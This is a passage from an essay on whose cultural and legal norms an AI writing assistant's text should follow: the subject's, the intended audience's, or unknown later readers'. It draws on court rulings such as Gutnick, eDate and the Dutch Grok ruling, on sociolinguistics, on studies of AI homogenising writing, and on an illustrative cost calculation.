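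The people in these pictures had no part in the exchange. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under the country's privacy law, notes that most had probably posted their photographs for unrelated reasons, such as sharing a holiday with friends, and that some had not posted them at all. The companies had no process for asking for these people's consent and argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The Commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool and offered it commercially. The Commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical, but found that this did not reduce the companies' obligations.

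A rule that depended only on the user's location would protect these people poorly. Suppose a company blocked such edits only for users in countries that prohibit them. A woman in Amsterdam would be protected from users in the Netherlands, but a user in a country without a ban could still edit her photograph without her consent, despite the Dutch ban, and post the result where her colleagues would see it.

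X's restriction on editing images was broader than its block on generating them. The Amsterdam court records that on 14 January 2026 X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. According to the German broadcaster DW, X said this restriction applied to all users. DW also reports that X blocked the generation of such images only in jurisdictions where they were illegal. The companies' lawyers later wrote that by 20 January the safeguards on images of real people in revealing clothes applied globally.

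So people formally had the same protection wherever they lived, but in practice it was incomplete. On 9 March the Dutch foundation Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked.

Offlimits sued, and the Amsterdam District Court based the scope of its order on the subject's residence. It barred xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million. The ban applies wherever the user is. The court reasoned that even if X helps spread such an image abroad, the damage to a Dutch resident occurs in the Netherlands.

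An order of this kind protects the woman in Amsterdam from users everywhere, but it doesn't protect a woman in Brazil. Because a photograph seldom shows where its subject lives, a developer would probably have to extend the same protection to everyone. The case tests the connecting factor but not a real clash of norms, because it involved laws rather than informal norms and few communities approve of such images. The court also made the ban depend on each person's consent rather than on what Dutch people generally think about nudity, so a subject can be stricter or more permissive than the community's norm.

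### Criticism, dissent and membership

If a community's norms governed everything written about it, the community could forbid criticism of itself. Suppose a journalist asks an assistant to summarise the evidence of abuse in a religious order, and the order's norms forbid outsiders to discuss its internal affairs. An assistant that followed those norms would refuse, which would protect the abusers.

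Someone who favours the subject's norms could apply them only to material that the community itself restricts, such as the names of the recently dead or pictures of a closed ceremony. The norms would not cover judgments about the community's conduct or the evidence for those judgments. This answers most of the objection, but sometimes the evidence is itself restricted material. If a secret initiation injures children, a writer cannot report the injuries without describing part of the rite. The interests of the children, who are subjects too, then seem to matter much more than the secrecy.

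The rule could also silence dissenters. If a former member of the order asks for help with a memoir, she is both the user and one of the subjects. Her former superiors may state the order's norms publicly. If the rule relied on their account, "the subject's norms" would mean some subjects' norms applied to others, and her superiors could control her story.

The assistant can't apply the rule without assigning the subject to a community, and the subject is not there to object. A wrong guess would repeat the mistake of the Dutch colonial categories. The assistant can reduce the risk by relying on what the subject has said publicly or what the subject's family says now. When it has neither, it has little basis for preferring one community's norms to another's.

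### Individuals, groups and the dead

These difficulties grow with the size of the group. In two rulings on online publication, the EU's highest court has distinguished individuals from large groups. Both rulings concern which court may hear a claim, not which law applies.

The 2011 ruling known as *eDate* joined two disputes. According to the University of Aberdeen's case summary, *eDate Advertising GmbH v X*, a man living in Germany sued an Austrian company, and the French actor Olivier Martinez and his father sued an English one. The German claimant had been convicted of murder and wanted the Austrian company's website to stop using his full name. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Joined Cases C-509/09 and C-161/10* (2011), people in their position may sue at home for all the damage that a website has caused them. Lawyers call this place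 the person's *centre of interests*, and the blog Conflict of Laws notes that it is regularly also their domicile.

The Court thought this was fair to publishers as well, because a publisher who puts a text online can know where the people named in it have their centres of interests, and so can foresee where they might sue. An AI assistant is in a similar position, since the request usually identifies the subject before the assistant writes anything, although a name does not always reveal which community the subject belongs to.

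Under *eDate*, subjects can sue in a court near home, but that court may not hold a website covered by the EU's e-commerce directive to stricter requirements than those of the website's home state. The murderer could have his complaint heard in Germany, but he was not guaranteed to win. An AI developer could likewise give subjects a way to complain without promising to follow their norms.

The other ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mittelbayerischer Verlag KG v SM* (2021), concerned a regional newspaper in Regensburg, Germany. In 2017 its website carried an article about a Jewish Holocaust survivor whose sister "was murdered in the Polish extermination camp of Treblinka". Nazi Germany had run the camp in occupied Poland. The newspaper corrected the phrase a few hours after publication, following an email from the Polish consulate in Munich. SM, a Polish survivor of Auschwitz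 living in Warsaw, sued there for injury to his national identity and dignity, although the article did not mention him.

The Court held that he could not use the centre-of-interests rule. That rule requires "objective and verifiable elements" in the text that identify the claimant, directly or indirectly, as an individual. Belonging to a vast group is not enough, because its members may live in any EU country. If each could sue at home for the whole damage, the newspaper could face claims in any member state and could not predict which. The Court also did not want jurisdiction to depend solely on a claimant's sensitivity.

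This reasoning also limits group claims over norms, though not completely. One Pole could tell an assistant that a sentence offends the nation and another could disagree, and neither has authority to speak for the rest. But an assistant needs to know what Poles generally expect, not where each of them lives, and people in many countries can share an expectation. The ruling is therefore a good reason to doubt that one member's objection represents a nation's norm, but it gives little reason to ignore a norm that the nation plainly has. The Polish Government took a more generous view of individual claims. According to *Opinion of Mr Bobek* (Bobek, 2021), the adviser's opinion to the Court in this case, the Government considered that a statement about a whole nation can infringe a person's rights if it affects that person individually.

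An assistant should avoid the phrase itself for accuracy, because it could mislead readers about who ran Treblinka. That reason holds whatever the nationality of the user or the readers, so the assistant doesn't need a rule for choosing whose norms apply.

Small groups fall between SM's nation and a named individual. A paragraph about a village's five elders may identify each of them even if it names none, and the user can often ask them about it. A religion with a billion followers has no comparable group for the user to ask. Such a religion may also have great power over people outside it, who then have good reason to discuss it in their own terms. The norms of a nation or religion seem better suited to deciding wording, such as what to call a people or a holy place, than to deciding whether a writer may raise a topic.

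A living subject can give permission, explain a preference or correct an error, so the assistant can suggest that the user ask the subject before it relies on any general custom. The law often protects the dead less than the living. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, does not cover dead people's personal data. After a death, the subject's claim passes to relatives and the community, who may be good guides to the dead person's wishes but also have interests of their own. A dictator's children may ask writers not to mention his crimes. Their grief deserves tact, but it does not outweigh his victims' claim to an accurate account. How recently the person died also matters, because a note about someone who died last month can hurt relatives in a way that a note about a medieval king cannot.

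### Indigenous authority over data

Indigenous communities have the clearest claim to decide how others write about them. Under the Australian protocols, writers should consult a dead person's family about using the person's name and image. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which apply a related idea to data of every kind. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

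Of the CARE principles, "Authority to control" is the one that resembles a choice rule. It holds that Indigenous peoples have rights and interests in data about their people, lands and knowledge, and should govern how others collect and use it. The alliance wrote CARE to complement the earlier FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of ceremonial songs could meet every FAIR standard even if the singers had never agreed to its publication. Under CARE, their community would have a say in whether the database should exist and who could use it.

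This claim is stronger than a nation's or a religion's for several reasons. Many Indigenous communities have a council, a cultural centre or recognised elders to consult, so a writer has less need to guess. The claim mainly concerns material that the community looks after under its own rules, so outsiders are still free to criticise a council's spending or a leader's conduct. Outsiders have also often taken such material without permission and gained from it when the community did not, which gives communities good reason to want control over it rather than just consideration.

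CARE does not settle every case. A council and a family may disagree about a painter's name, and outsiders cannot use the principles to decide between them. Other artists, buyers and historians also have an interest in a professional painter's exhibitions and prizes, which are part of the public record of art. And by the time the curator asks for her note, the AI developer may already have trained the model on articles and photographs that the community would not have released. Giving the community authority over the response would come too late to prevent this, so a developer who took CARE seriously would have to consult communities when it collected the data.

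### Insiders and outsiders

Even an assistant that follows a community's rule about names may describe that community from someone else's point of view. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) studied this in *InsideOut* by giving five language models the role of a reporter interviewing local people in ten countries. Their 4,000 prompts varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. Another model then judged whether the reporter in each resulting script sounded like an insider, who shares some background with the interviewee, or an outsider, who needs the culture explained.

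In interviews set in the United States, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 5% to 21% of scripts, depending on the model. The range was 42% to 52% for China and 73% to 94% for Papua New Guinea. Distinctive words in the US scripts included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those in the Papua New Guinea scripts included "feathers", "headdresses" and "tribes".

Missing knowledge did not seem to explain this, because giving ChatGPT relevant material from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help in a preliminary test. Wan and colleagues had more success with methods that made the models check their scripts for assumptions and stereotypes. These narrowed the gap, but largely by making the reporter an outsider more often, whichever country the script was about. With the most effective method for ChatGPT, the share of outsider scripts rose from 0% to 80% for the United States, and it also rose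 for Papua New Guinea, from 81% to 98%.

An outsider's stance is not always a fault. A reporter may ask for an explanation because readers need one, and an assistant that wrote as though it belonged to a community could offend its members. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and four of the five were small, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants. Still, the study shows a problem that a rule for choosing which community's norms apply would not fix. For example, a catalogue note could omit the painter's name, as the family wished, but still describe the family's customs as curiosities.

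### Separating the subject from the recipient

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* offers a more exact way to describe what a subject can object to. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of its social context. Her mature account describes each flow by five parameters:

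- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent

A patient can properly share their diagnosis with a doctor in confidence. If the doctor then sends it to the patient's employer, the subject and the information stay the same, but the disclosure breaks medical norms because the sender, the recipient and the conditions have changed.

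Under the theory, whether the assistant may use the painter's name in the catalogue case depends on who will receive it. The family might accept the curator using the name in a letter to the estate's lawyer, yet object to it appearing on a public web page during mourning. An assistant that considered the recipient could help with the letter at once and raise the custom only when the curator asked for the catalogue note. A rule based only on the subject would treat both requests alike, and would probably be too strict about the letter.

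The theory works best when everyone agrees which context applies. The catalogue note belongs to two contexts, art publishing and mourning, which have conflicting norms about the name. Nissenbaum adds a test for disputed flows of information, which involves weighing the interests they affect and judging whether they serve the purposes of the context. The test makes the disagreement clearer, but the curator and the family could apply it in good faith and still reach different answers. It also applies only to information about people, so it could help with the name and the portrait, but not with a critic's low opinion of the paintings.

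## The intended audience

Users often say who will read or hear a text, as when they ask for a eulogy to give in a village church, a letter to a landlord or a talk for twelve-year-olds. The assistant can then use the *intended audience*, the people the user says the text is for, as the connecting factor and follow their norms. The text may also reach a downstream audience.

Suppose the curator will also speak at a private dinner in London for forty people who collect the painter's work. She asks the assistant to write the speech and says who will be there. None of the painter's relatives is invited. The collectors expect a speaker to name the dead, and they like after-dinner speeches to be funny.

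### Audience design

The sociolinguist Allan Bell used the term *audience design* for the way speakers adapt their language to their listeners. In *Language Style as Audience Design*, Bell (1984) compared four New Zealand newsreaders who each read the news on two radio stations that shared studios, one of which had a higher-status audience. All four pronounced the "t" in words like "writer" as a "d" more often on the station with the lower-status audience. Because the speaker, the setting and the kind of text were the same, Bell attributed the difference to the audience.

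He distinguishes four kinds of listener by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation ("ratifies" them) and addresses them.

| Role | Known | Ratified | Addressed | At the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes | A collector whom the curator turns to and thanks |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | The other guests at that moment |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No | The waiters |
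| Eavesdropper | No | No | No | Someone listening unnoticed in the corridor |

Bell hypothesizes that each role affects the speaker's style less than the one above it, and that eavesdroppers cannot affect it at all. Some of his evidence comes from recordings of a Hawaiian creole speaker known as Sailor. When Sailor talked to an outside researcher instead of a friend, three features of his speech shifted towards standard English by an average of 62%. When the researcher joined a group of Sailor's friends, the shift was 29%. These results fit the hypothesis, but they cover only three features of one man's speech.

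The sociologist Erving Goffman drew similar distinctions. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), he argues that the word "hearer" is too crude, because someone can be an official participant without listening, or listen without being one. He calls outsiders within earshot "bystanders" and thinks they are usually present. Under the rules of etiquette, they should act as if they were absent. A waiter who finds the curator's speech too familiar therefore has a weak complaint, since she was not speaking to him.

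The audience's norms should normally govern tone, forms of address and what counts as offensive language, because the effect of these depends on how the listener takes them. A French speaker who calls a stranger *tu* instead of *vous* has been rude if the stranger takes it as rude, whatever the custom in the speaker's own family. The assistant should write the curator's jokes and thanks to suit the collectors, even if people elsewhere would find them stiff or flippant.

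A writer who knows the audience may still adapt to it badly. Bell describes an experiment in which Thai speakers talked to two people who both spoke standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. Because of what they assumed about her, the speakers shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels when talking to her, and so away from how she actually spoke. An assistant told that "the readers are Aboriginal" could make the same mistake in writing. Speakers can also adapt so much that listeners feel patronised.

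In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell lists the linguist Nikolas Coupland's objections to audience design, including that it overstates the listener's role and leaves too little room for the speaker's creativity. Bell accepts some of these criticisms. The theory is also limited as a guide for an assistant, because it describes how people speak but offers little guidance on how they ought to speak of someone who is neither the speaker nor a listener.

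### Speaking about someone who is absent

Suppose the curator asks for a joke that mimics the painter's English and ridicules the family's mourning custom, and all forty guests would laugh at it. If the audience's norms governed content as well as tone, the assistant could write the joke.

Goffman's essay opens at a bill-signing in the Oval Office in 1973, where President Nixon teased the reporter Helen Thomas for wearing trousers, had her turn around in front of the officials and told her to change. The other reporters roared with laughter. The joke succeeded by the norms of that room, but Goffman points out that it forced a woman who was there to work into a sexual and domestic role. The laughter is no evidence that Thomas was treated fairly. Unlike an absent subject, she could at least answer the president.

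There is a case for letting the audience decide. Nobody at the dinner is offended, and the family will probably never hear of the joke. People also need some freedom to speak loosely among themselves, as when an employee complains to a friend about her manager. If every absent person's sensibilities counted in full, private talk would hardly be possible.

But a person can be harmed by words they never hear. Defamation law, which protects reputation, depends on this. In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), four judges of the High Court of Australia explained that a defamatory text does its harm when a reader, listener or observer understands it. The harm is to other people's opinion of the subject. On this view, a sympathetic audience makes the joke worse, because guests who already look down on the painter's community are the most likely to believe what it implies.

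The judges also cite the jurist Frederick Pollock, who suggested in 1887 that the law of slander had perhaps gone wrong by basing claims on the damage rather than the insult. If the insult is the wrong, it does not matter who is listening. The guests' approval does not excuse the joke on either view.

The subject still can't veto honest criticism, though the collectors' customs can reasonably determine whether it belongs at a dinner. The audience's norms can also make a speech more restrained than the subject would require, but they can't remove protection that the subject has for reasons unrelated to the audience.

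As with the letter to the estate's lawyer, the family might accept the use of the painter's name where no relative will hear it. The joke is different, because contempt for a person or a people can do harm in front of almost anyone. So the assistant has to consider how content could do harm. If the harm depends on who is listening, the intended audience is relevant to content too.

### Legal rules based on readers

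Several legal rules already use readers or users as a connecting factor. They differ in how much a publisher has to foresee.

*Gutnick* concerned an article called "Unholy Gains", which the US company Dow Jones published on a subscription website in October 2000. Joseph Gutnick, a businessman living in the Australian state of Victoria, said the article defamed him by portraying him as a money-launderer. He sued in Victoria and claimed only for damage to his reputation there. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were, so New Jersey law should apply. Otherwise, it said, a web publisher would have to consider the law of every country on earth.

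The High Court rejected this. Publication requires one party to make a text available and another to receive it in a form they can understand. A web page is therefore published where the reader downloads it, so Victorian law applied. The judges did not accept that publishers need a single law for certainty. They also doubted that Dow Jones's rule was certain, because it made an exception for servers in "adventitious or opportunistic" places, and a company may choose a country for its servers simply because it is cheap.

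Under this rule, the publisher must foresee every place where people will read the text and the subject has a reputation. The judges thought this manageable because knowing who the subject is nearly always tells the publisher which defamation law matters. The publisher of an article about a Melbourne businessman must check Victorian law, but not Afghanistan's. One article may still have to satisfy several laws, although substantial damages are available only where the subject has a reputation, and a judgment may be worth little where the publisher has no assets. The readers' location counted because the subject's reputation was there too, so *Gutnick* is weaker support for following the readers' norms than it first appears.

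European courts often ask the narrower question of whom a website is directed at. In *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*, decided together in 2010, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered when a trader directs its business at consumers in another member state, which can allow them to sue at home. It held that the trader must have intended to deal with consumers there, and that their being able to open the site is not enough. Signs of that intention include a foreign language or currency, a telephone number with an international code, and a web address ending in another country's domain. The court applied a similar test to trade marks in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011). For injuries to reputation, however, it looks to the subject's centre of interests.

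Under a targeting rule, a publisher has to anticipate the laws of only the countries it has chosen to address. This is much easier for the publisher, but readers who come across the text uninvited cannot rely on their own law. When a user tells an assistant that a brochure is for customers in Lyon, she has targeted them about as plainly as anyone can. An English-language catalogue without prices has few such signs, so the test would be of little help in deciding whom it targets.

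The EU's AI Act similarly considers where AI output is used. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, who use them professionally, outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it. A recruiter in Texas who ranks job applicants with an AI system for a firm in Berlin could be covered. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which suggests that accidental use should not count, but the article itself does not mention intention. A company must therefore foresee where its customers will use the results. It must then either comply with whatever duties the Act attaches to that kind of system or keep the output out of the Union through a contract or a technical block. It is unclear whether someone in Paris "uses" the curator's note merely by reading it.

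Section 321 of the American Law Institute's principles on intellectual property (2008) covers infringement that happens everywhere at once, such as posting a film online. The principles are proposals by a private body of lawyers, not legislation. Courts would ordinarily apply each country's law to the part of the infringement that occurred there. Section 321, as reproduced with commentary by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, instead allows the court to apply the law of one or a few countries closely connected to the dispute. The court can consider where the parties live, where they invested and worked, and the main markets they targeted. Either party may then prove that a particular country's law would give a different result.

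In the drafters' example, Alexandra, who lives in Xandia, puts a 1930 film on her website. The copyright owner lives in Patria and made the film there. Copyright lasts 95 years from publication in both countries, but only 50 in a third country, Tertia. The court can apply Patria's law to the worldwide claim, and Alexandra can reduce the damages by showing that the film is free to use in Tertia.

Alexandra has to foresee one main law, plus any exceptions she wants to rely on. Proving those exceptions costs money, and the drafters concede that it could lead to as much argument about foreign law as applying every country's law in turn. They considered using the law of the place where the text or film originates, as an EU directive does for satellite broadcasts. That would be simpler, but it would encourage infringers to move to permissive countries, and the place of origin can be hard to find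 on digital networks.

An assistant could similarly follow the norms of the main intended audience and make exceptions for communities known to differ. But Alexandra's exception works because a court can divide damages by country, which the curator cannot do with a sentence.

### One text for everyone, or a version for each reader

A publisher can avoid that problem by giving different readers different texts. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Google Maps showed the new name to users in the United States, the old one to users in Mexico and both to users elsewhere.

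The Associated Press (AP), a news agency with customers around the world, kept one text for all of them. Its guidance was to use "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging Trump's new name, on the ground that a global agency must use place names that all audiences recognise. But the same guidance adopted his change from Denali to Mount McKinley, on the ground that the mountain lies solely in the United States and the president has authority over federal names there. AP therefore considered where a place is as well as what its audience expects. The National Geographic Society's maps similarly follow international usage for multinational names and national policy for domestic ones.

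Other publishers used both names. Nieman Lab's *Trump wants news outlets to get on board with "Gulf of America"* (2025), which collected several news organisations' policies, found that the newspaper group Gannett planned to print the two together. National Geographic added a label for the part of the Gulf that the US government had renamed and, where there was room, a note explaining the change.

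Under Google's method, most viewers don't see a name that their own government rejects, but the company has to know where each viewer is, and a Mexican on holiday in Texas would see the American name. People in the two countries also no longer see the same map, and the method doesn't help someone who objects to the name that others see.

Anyone can inspect AP's method, but a single text can offend a powerful reader. The White House barred AP's reporters from several events. AP's chief Washington photographer told the court, "We're basically dead in the water on major stories" (Goudsward, 2025, *Judge lifts Trump White House restrictions on AP while lawsuit proceeds*). In April 2025 a federal judge ordered the White House to restore access while the case continued, but an appeals court suspended much of that order in June.

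An AI assistant can vary names by location, as Google does, only while it controls what each reader sees. Within the chat, it can give a user in Mexico City one name and a user in Houston another. Once a user copies the response into an email or a catalogue, every reader sees the same words. The curator could ask for two versions and have her website show one or the other depending on the visitor's country, but then the website rather than the assistant would vary the text, and a relative of the painter living in London would get the British version.

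A response that will be read outside the chat can follow AP, or Gannett and National Geographic, because a single wording or an explanatory note stays with the text. Printing both names works for the Gulf, because few readers are hurt by seeing the other name. It does not help with the painter's name, which the note would still contain. AP's standard of recognition would also favour using the name, because collectors and historians know the painter by it and most would not recognise a substitute. That is a good reason to use it at the dinner. But a relative may read the catalogue, and how widely the name is recognised is irrelevant to whether she should have to see it.

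## Audiences that cannot be known when the text is written

A rule that applies the intended audience's norms works only if someone can identify that audience. An assistant may be unable to do so for three reasons.

Sometimes the user knows who the readers are but has not mentioned them. If the curator asks for "a few lines about the painter for Thursday", she may mean a staff meeting with six colleagues, which the AI could learn by asking one question.

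Sometimes nobody knows who will read a text when it is written. Suppose a user wants a short biography of a painter for her files. Next year she might use it for a wall label, a school worksheet or a grant application, each with different readers. She won't know who the readers are until she chooses a use.

In the catalogue case, people can keep finding, copying and forwarding the note for as long as it is online, so no one will ever be able to list all its readers. At most, the curator can estimate what kinds of people will read it and in what proportions. A text can also move from one condition to another, as when a colleague pastes the lines from Thursday's meeting into a press release.

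### From Plato to context collapse

The complaint that writers cannot choose their readers is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but do not answer questions, and a written speech repeats the same words whatever a reader asks. It reaches people who understand it and people who have no interest in it alike. Socrates prefers the living speech of someone who knows the subject, which in Harold Fowler's 1914 translation knows "to whom it should speak, and before whom to be silent". A curator talking about a painter in person can stop when she learns that his niece is in the room, but she cannot do that in a catalogue.

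In *Writer's Audience is Always a Fiction*, a 1974 lecture published as an essay the following year, the American scholar Walter Ong explained how writers cope with not knowing their readers. He argued that writer and reader both have to assume a fictional role, even in the most personal letters. One of his examples is Hemingway, who writes "the river" as if the reader had been there and remembered it. Readers who were never there accept the role of an old companion.

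This works because most readers can take on a role that isn't theirs. For example, a collector in Oslo who isn't an expert on desert painting can easily read a note that addresses her as one. But a relative grieving for the painter probably can't read the note as if the painter's name were only information.

Social media made the problem more common. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, interviewed Twitter users about how they pictured their readers. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes their definition of *context collapse*, in which the site "flattens multiple audiences into one". A user who would speak differently to her parents, her manager and her friends has to write one message for all of them. Interviewees managed this with techniques such as aiming different posts at different readers and concealing what a post was about.

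Readers may also disagree about what kind of text they are reading. *Collapsed publics*, a study of academics on Twitter, examines the risks when the expectations of conversation and formal writing apply in the same place. Chatbot text is especially exposed to these risks because the user asks for it in a conversation and may then publish it.

### What an assistant adds to the problem

A Twitter user knows some of her followers and learns from their replies. An assistant usually sees one exchange, and nobody tells it later who read the text or how they reacted.

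The assistant's text may also appear under someone else's name. Socrates says that a written speech needs its author to defend it when people attack it. If the painter's niece objects to the catalogue note, she will write to the curator, who may not know why the assistant chose its wording or that other wordings were possible.

Other systems may then translate, summarise or quote the note. Even if the curator uses a substitute name, a search engine that combines her note with an older article could put the painter's name back into its summary, and neither she nor the assistant would know.

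The available figures measure only indirectly how often chatbots write for third parties. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. By mid-2025, writing made up 24% of all messages and about 40% of work-related messages. ChatGPT was then receiving 18 billion messages a week, so roughly four billion would have involved writing. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user supplied. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a press report on the study, 4.5% of all conversations involved translation, which often takes a text to readers its author did not have in mind.

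None of the categories records who would read the result. An email has a recipient, but a user may be the only reader of a summary she asks for. The figures also leave out business accounts and are more than a year old.

Some of this text reaches the open web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on English-language pages for the Pew Research Center. Of 10,000 pages sampled in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The program makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of the rise. In 2026, the share was 4.6% on .org sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. These figures don't measure how many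 people read each page.

### The reader a model assumes

A model's wording will suit some readers better than others, even if nobody tells it who the readers are. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email requesting leave. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

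The suggestions made the two groups' texts more alike, and Indian writing moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than American writing moved towards the Indians'. A program that guessed each author's country was right for 90.6% of the unaided texts but 83.5% of the assisted ones. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar did not explain the change.

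The content changed as well. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while the assisted essays focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Assisted essays on biryani left out regional details and added words like "aromatic". They read as though the writer were explaining India to a foreigner, although the essay tasks did not specify a reader. The study was small and used one model, but it suggests that a model falls back on its defaults when the user doesn't specify a reader.

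Convergence can go in other directions too. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a supervisor in their own languages. Each wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Direct drafts lowered the Japanese participants' score by 3.7, and indirect drafts raised the Americans' by 4.9. Drafts in each group's usual style changed the scores by only about 0.2 and 0.5 respectively.

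This result largely follows from how little people edited. On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft unlike the writer's own style was bound to produce a large change. The researchers had also chosen strongly contrasting drafts and analysed only people who opened both, and none of the emails were sent. Still, participants kept most of the draft even though they were writing to a supervisor, a known reader they had reason to please. A user with no particular reader in mind may have even less reason to change it.

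Studies of other kinds of writing report similar results. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that having a language model rewrite research abstracts weakened the traces of the author's native language. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because few researchers rewrite whole abstracts this way. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed.

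Some convergence helps writers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that biomedical papers written with AI help had more first authors from outside English-speaking countries than other papers. A plausible reason is that AI makes English-language conventions easier to meet, which would benefit those authors.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this trade-off mathematically. They represent a style as a set of frequencies of words and constructions. In the simplest version, everyone uses the same unchanging model, and each author's style settles at

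(1 − λ) × the author's preferred style + λ × the model's style,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pressure to conform. If λ is 0.8 for everyone, the difference between any two authors shrinks to a fifth of the difference between their preferred styles. Authors may conform more than is good for everyone, because each gains from being easy to read and ignores what others lose when a distinctive voice disappears. This is theory and simulation, and it concerns style rather than norms about content. But a writer who wants to be clear to absolutely anyone has a strong reason to conform.

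In the model, personalised systems can preserve diversity because they adapt to each writer. This protects the writer's voice but not the readers, since an assistant that had learned the curator's style perfectly could still print the name.

### The answering machine paradox

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about messages that someone records now and others hear later. Sidelle (1991) explains in *The Answering Machine Paradox* that nearly everyone who studies the words "I", "here" and "now" agrees that they refer to the speaker, place and time of the utterance. "I am not here now" should therefore be false whenever anyone says it, yet it seems true on an answering machine if the owner is out.

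Suppose a man leaves a note at eight in the morning for his wife, whom he expects home at five: "I am not here now. Meet me at the station in two hours." She gets home at seven. There are three obvious candidates for the context that fixes what "now" means:

- The context of writing makes it eight in the morning, when he was still in the house, so the first sentence is false and the meeting is at ten in the morning.
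- The context of intention makes it five, so he will be at the station at seven. The philosopher Stefano Predelli defends a view of this kind.
- The context of reading makes it seven, so he will be there at nine.

The intended context seems right here, because he planned the meeting around the time he expected her. For an ordinary answering machine, the time of hearing works well, since the owner has no particular caller in mind. Sidelle's solution, summarised on the philosophy repository PhilArchive, is that the owner makes a "deferred utterance". In *Shifty Characters*, Eliot Michaelson suggests instead that the rules for these words shift when people use them in recordings. *On detonating the metasemantics of indexicals in answering machine cases* observes that no theory has a widely accepted answer even to when the writer of a note says what is written in it.

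*Indexical speech acts and pornography* (Bianchi, 2008) discusses the philosopher Jennifer Saul's proposal to extend the parallel beyond what words refer to, so that it also covers what people do with words, such as warning or promising. The extended parallel is closer to the catalogue case, where the curator means the name as an honour but a relative may take it as an offence.

The parallel suggests only that a text read later has several contexts, and that someone has to decide which one counts for a given purpose. The context of writing corresponds roughly to the norms of the user or the place of deployment, the context of intention to the norms of the intended audience, and the context of reading to the norms of whoever reads the text.

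Resolving the paradox would not show which community's norms should govern. A theory of "now" explains what a message means, but the curator and the family would still disagree about whether a mourning norm should keep the painter's name out of print, since the name refers to the same person whoever reads it. Likewise, some courts treat a web page as published where someone reads it, but they do so to decide who is liable, not what the words mean.

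The paradox does offer a practical lesson about wording. "The painter died last month" will mislead someone who reads the catalogue in two years, so the assistant should give the date, which is clear whenever the catalogue is read. There is no similar solution for the name, because no wording of it suits every context of reading.

### A calculation with invented costs

If the assistant can't know the readers, it can still compare options by their effects on different kinds of reader. The losses in this example are invented, and 0 means the reader loses nothing. The "notice" is a warning before the name.

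| Version of the note | Cost to each member of the mourning community | Cost to each other reader |
|---|---|---|
| Name printed plainly | 50 | 0 |
| Name printed after a notice | 10 | 0.2 |
| Substitute name | 0 | 2 |

If *p* is the share of readers who belong to the mourning community, the expected loss per reader is 50*p* for the plain name, 10*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) for the notice, and 2(1 − *p*) for the substitute.

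The plain name is better than the notice when 50*p* is less than 10*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is below about 0.5%. The notice is better than the substitute when 10*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) is less than 2(1 − *p*), or *p* below about 15%. Above that, the substitute is best. The totals for 10,000 readers show the change:

| Members among 10,000 readers | Plain name | Notice | Substitute | Lowest total |
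|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.2%) | 1,000 | 2,196 | 19,960 | Plain name |
| 100 (1%) | 5,000 | 2,980 | 19,800 | Notice |
| 2,000 (20%) | 100,000 | 21,600 | 16,000 | Substitute |

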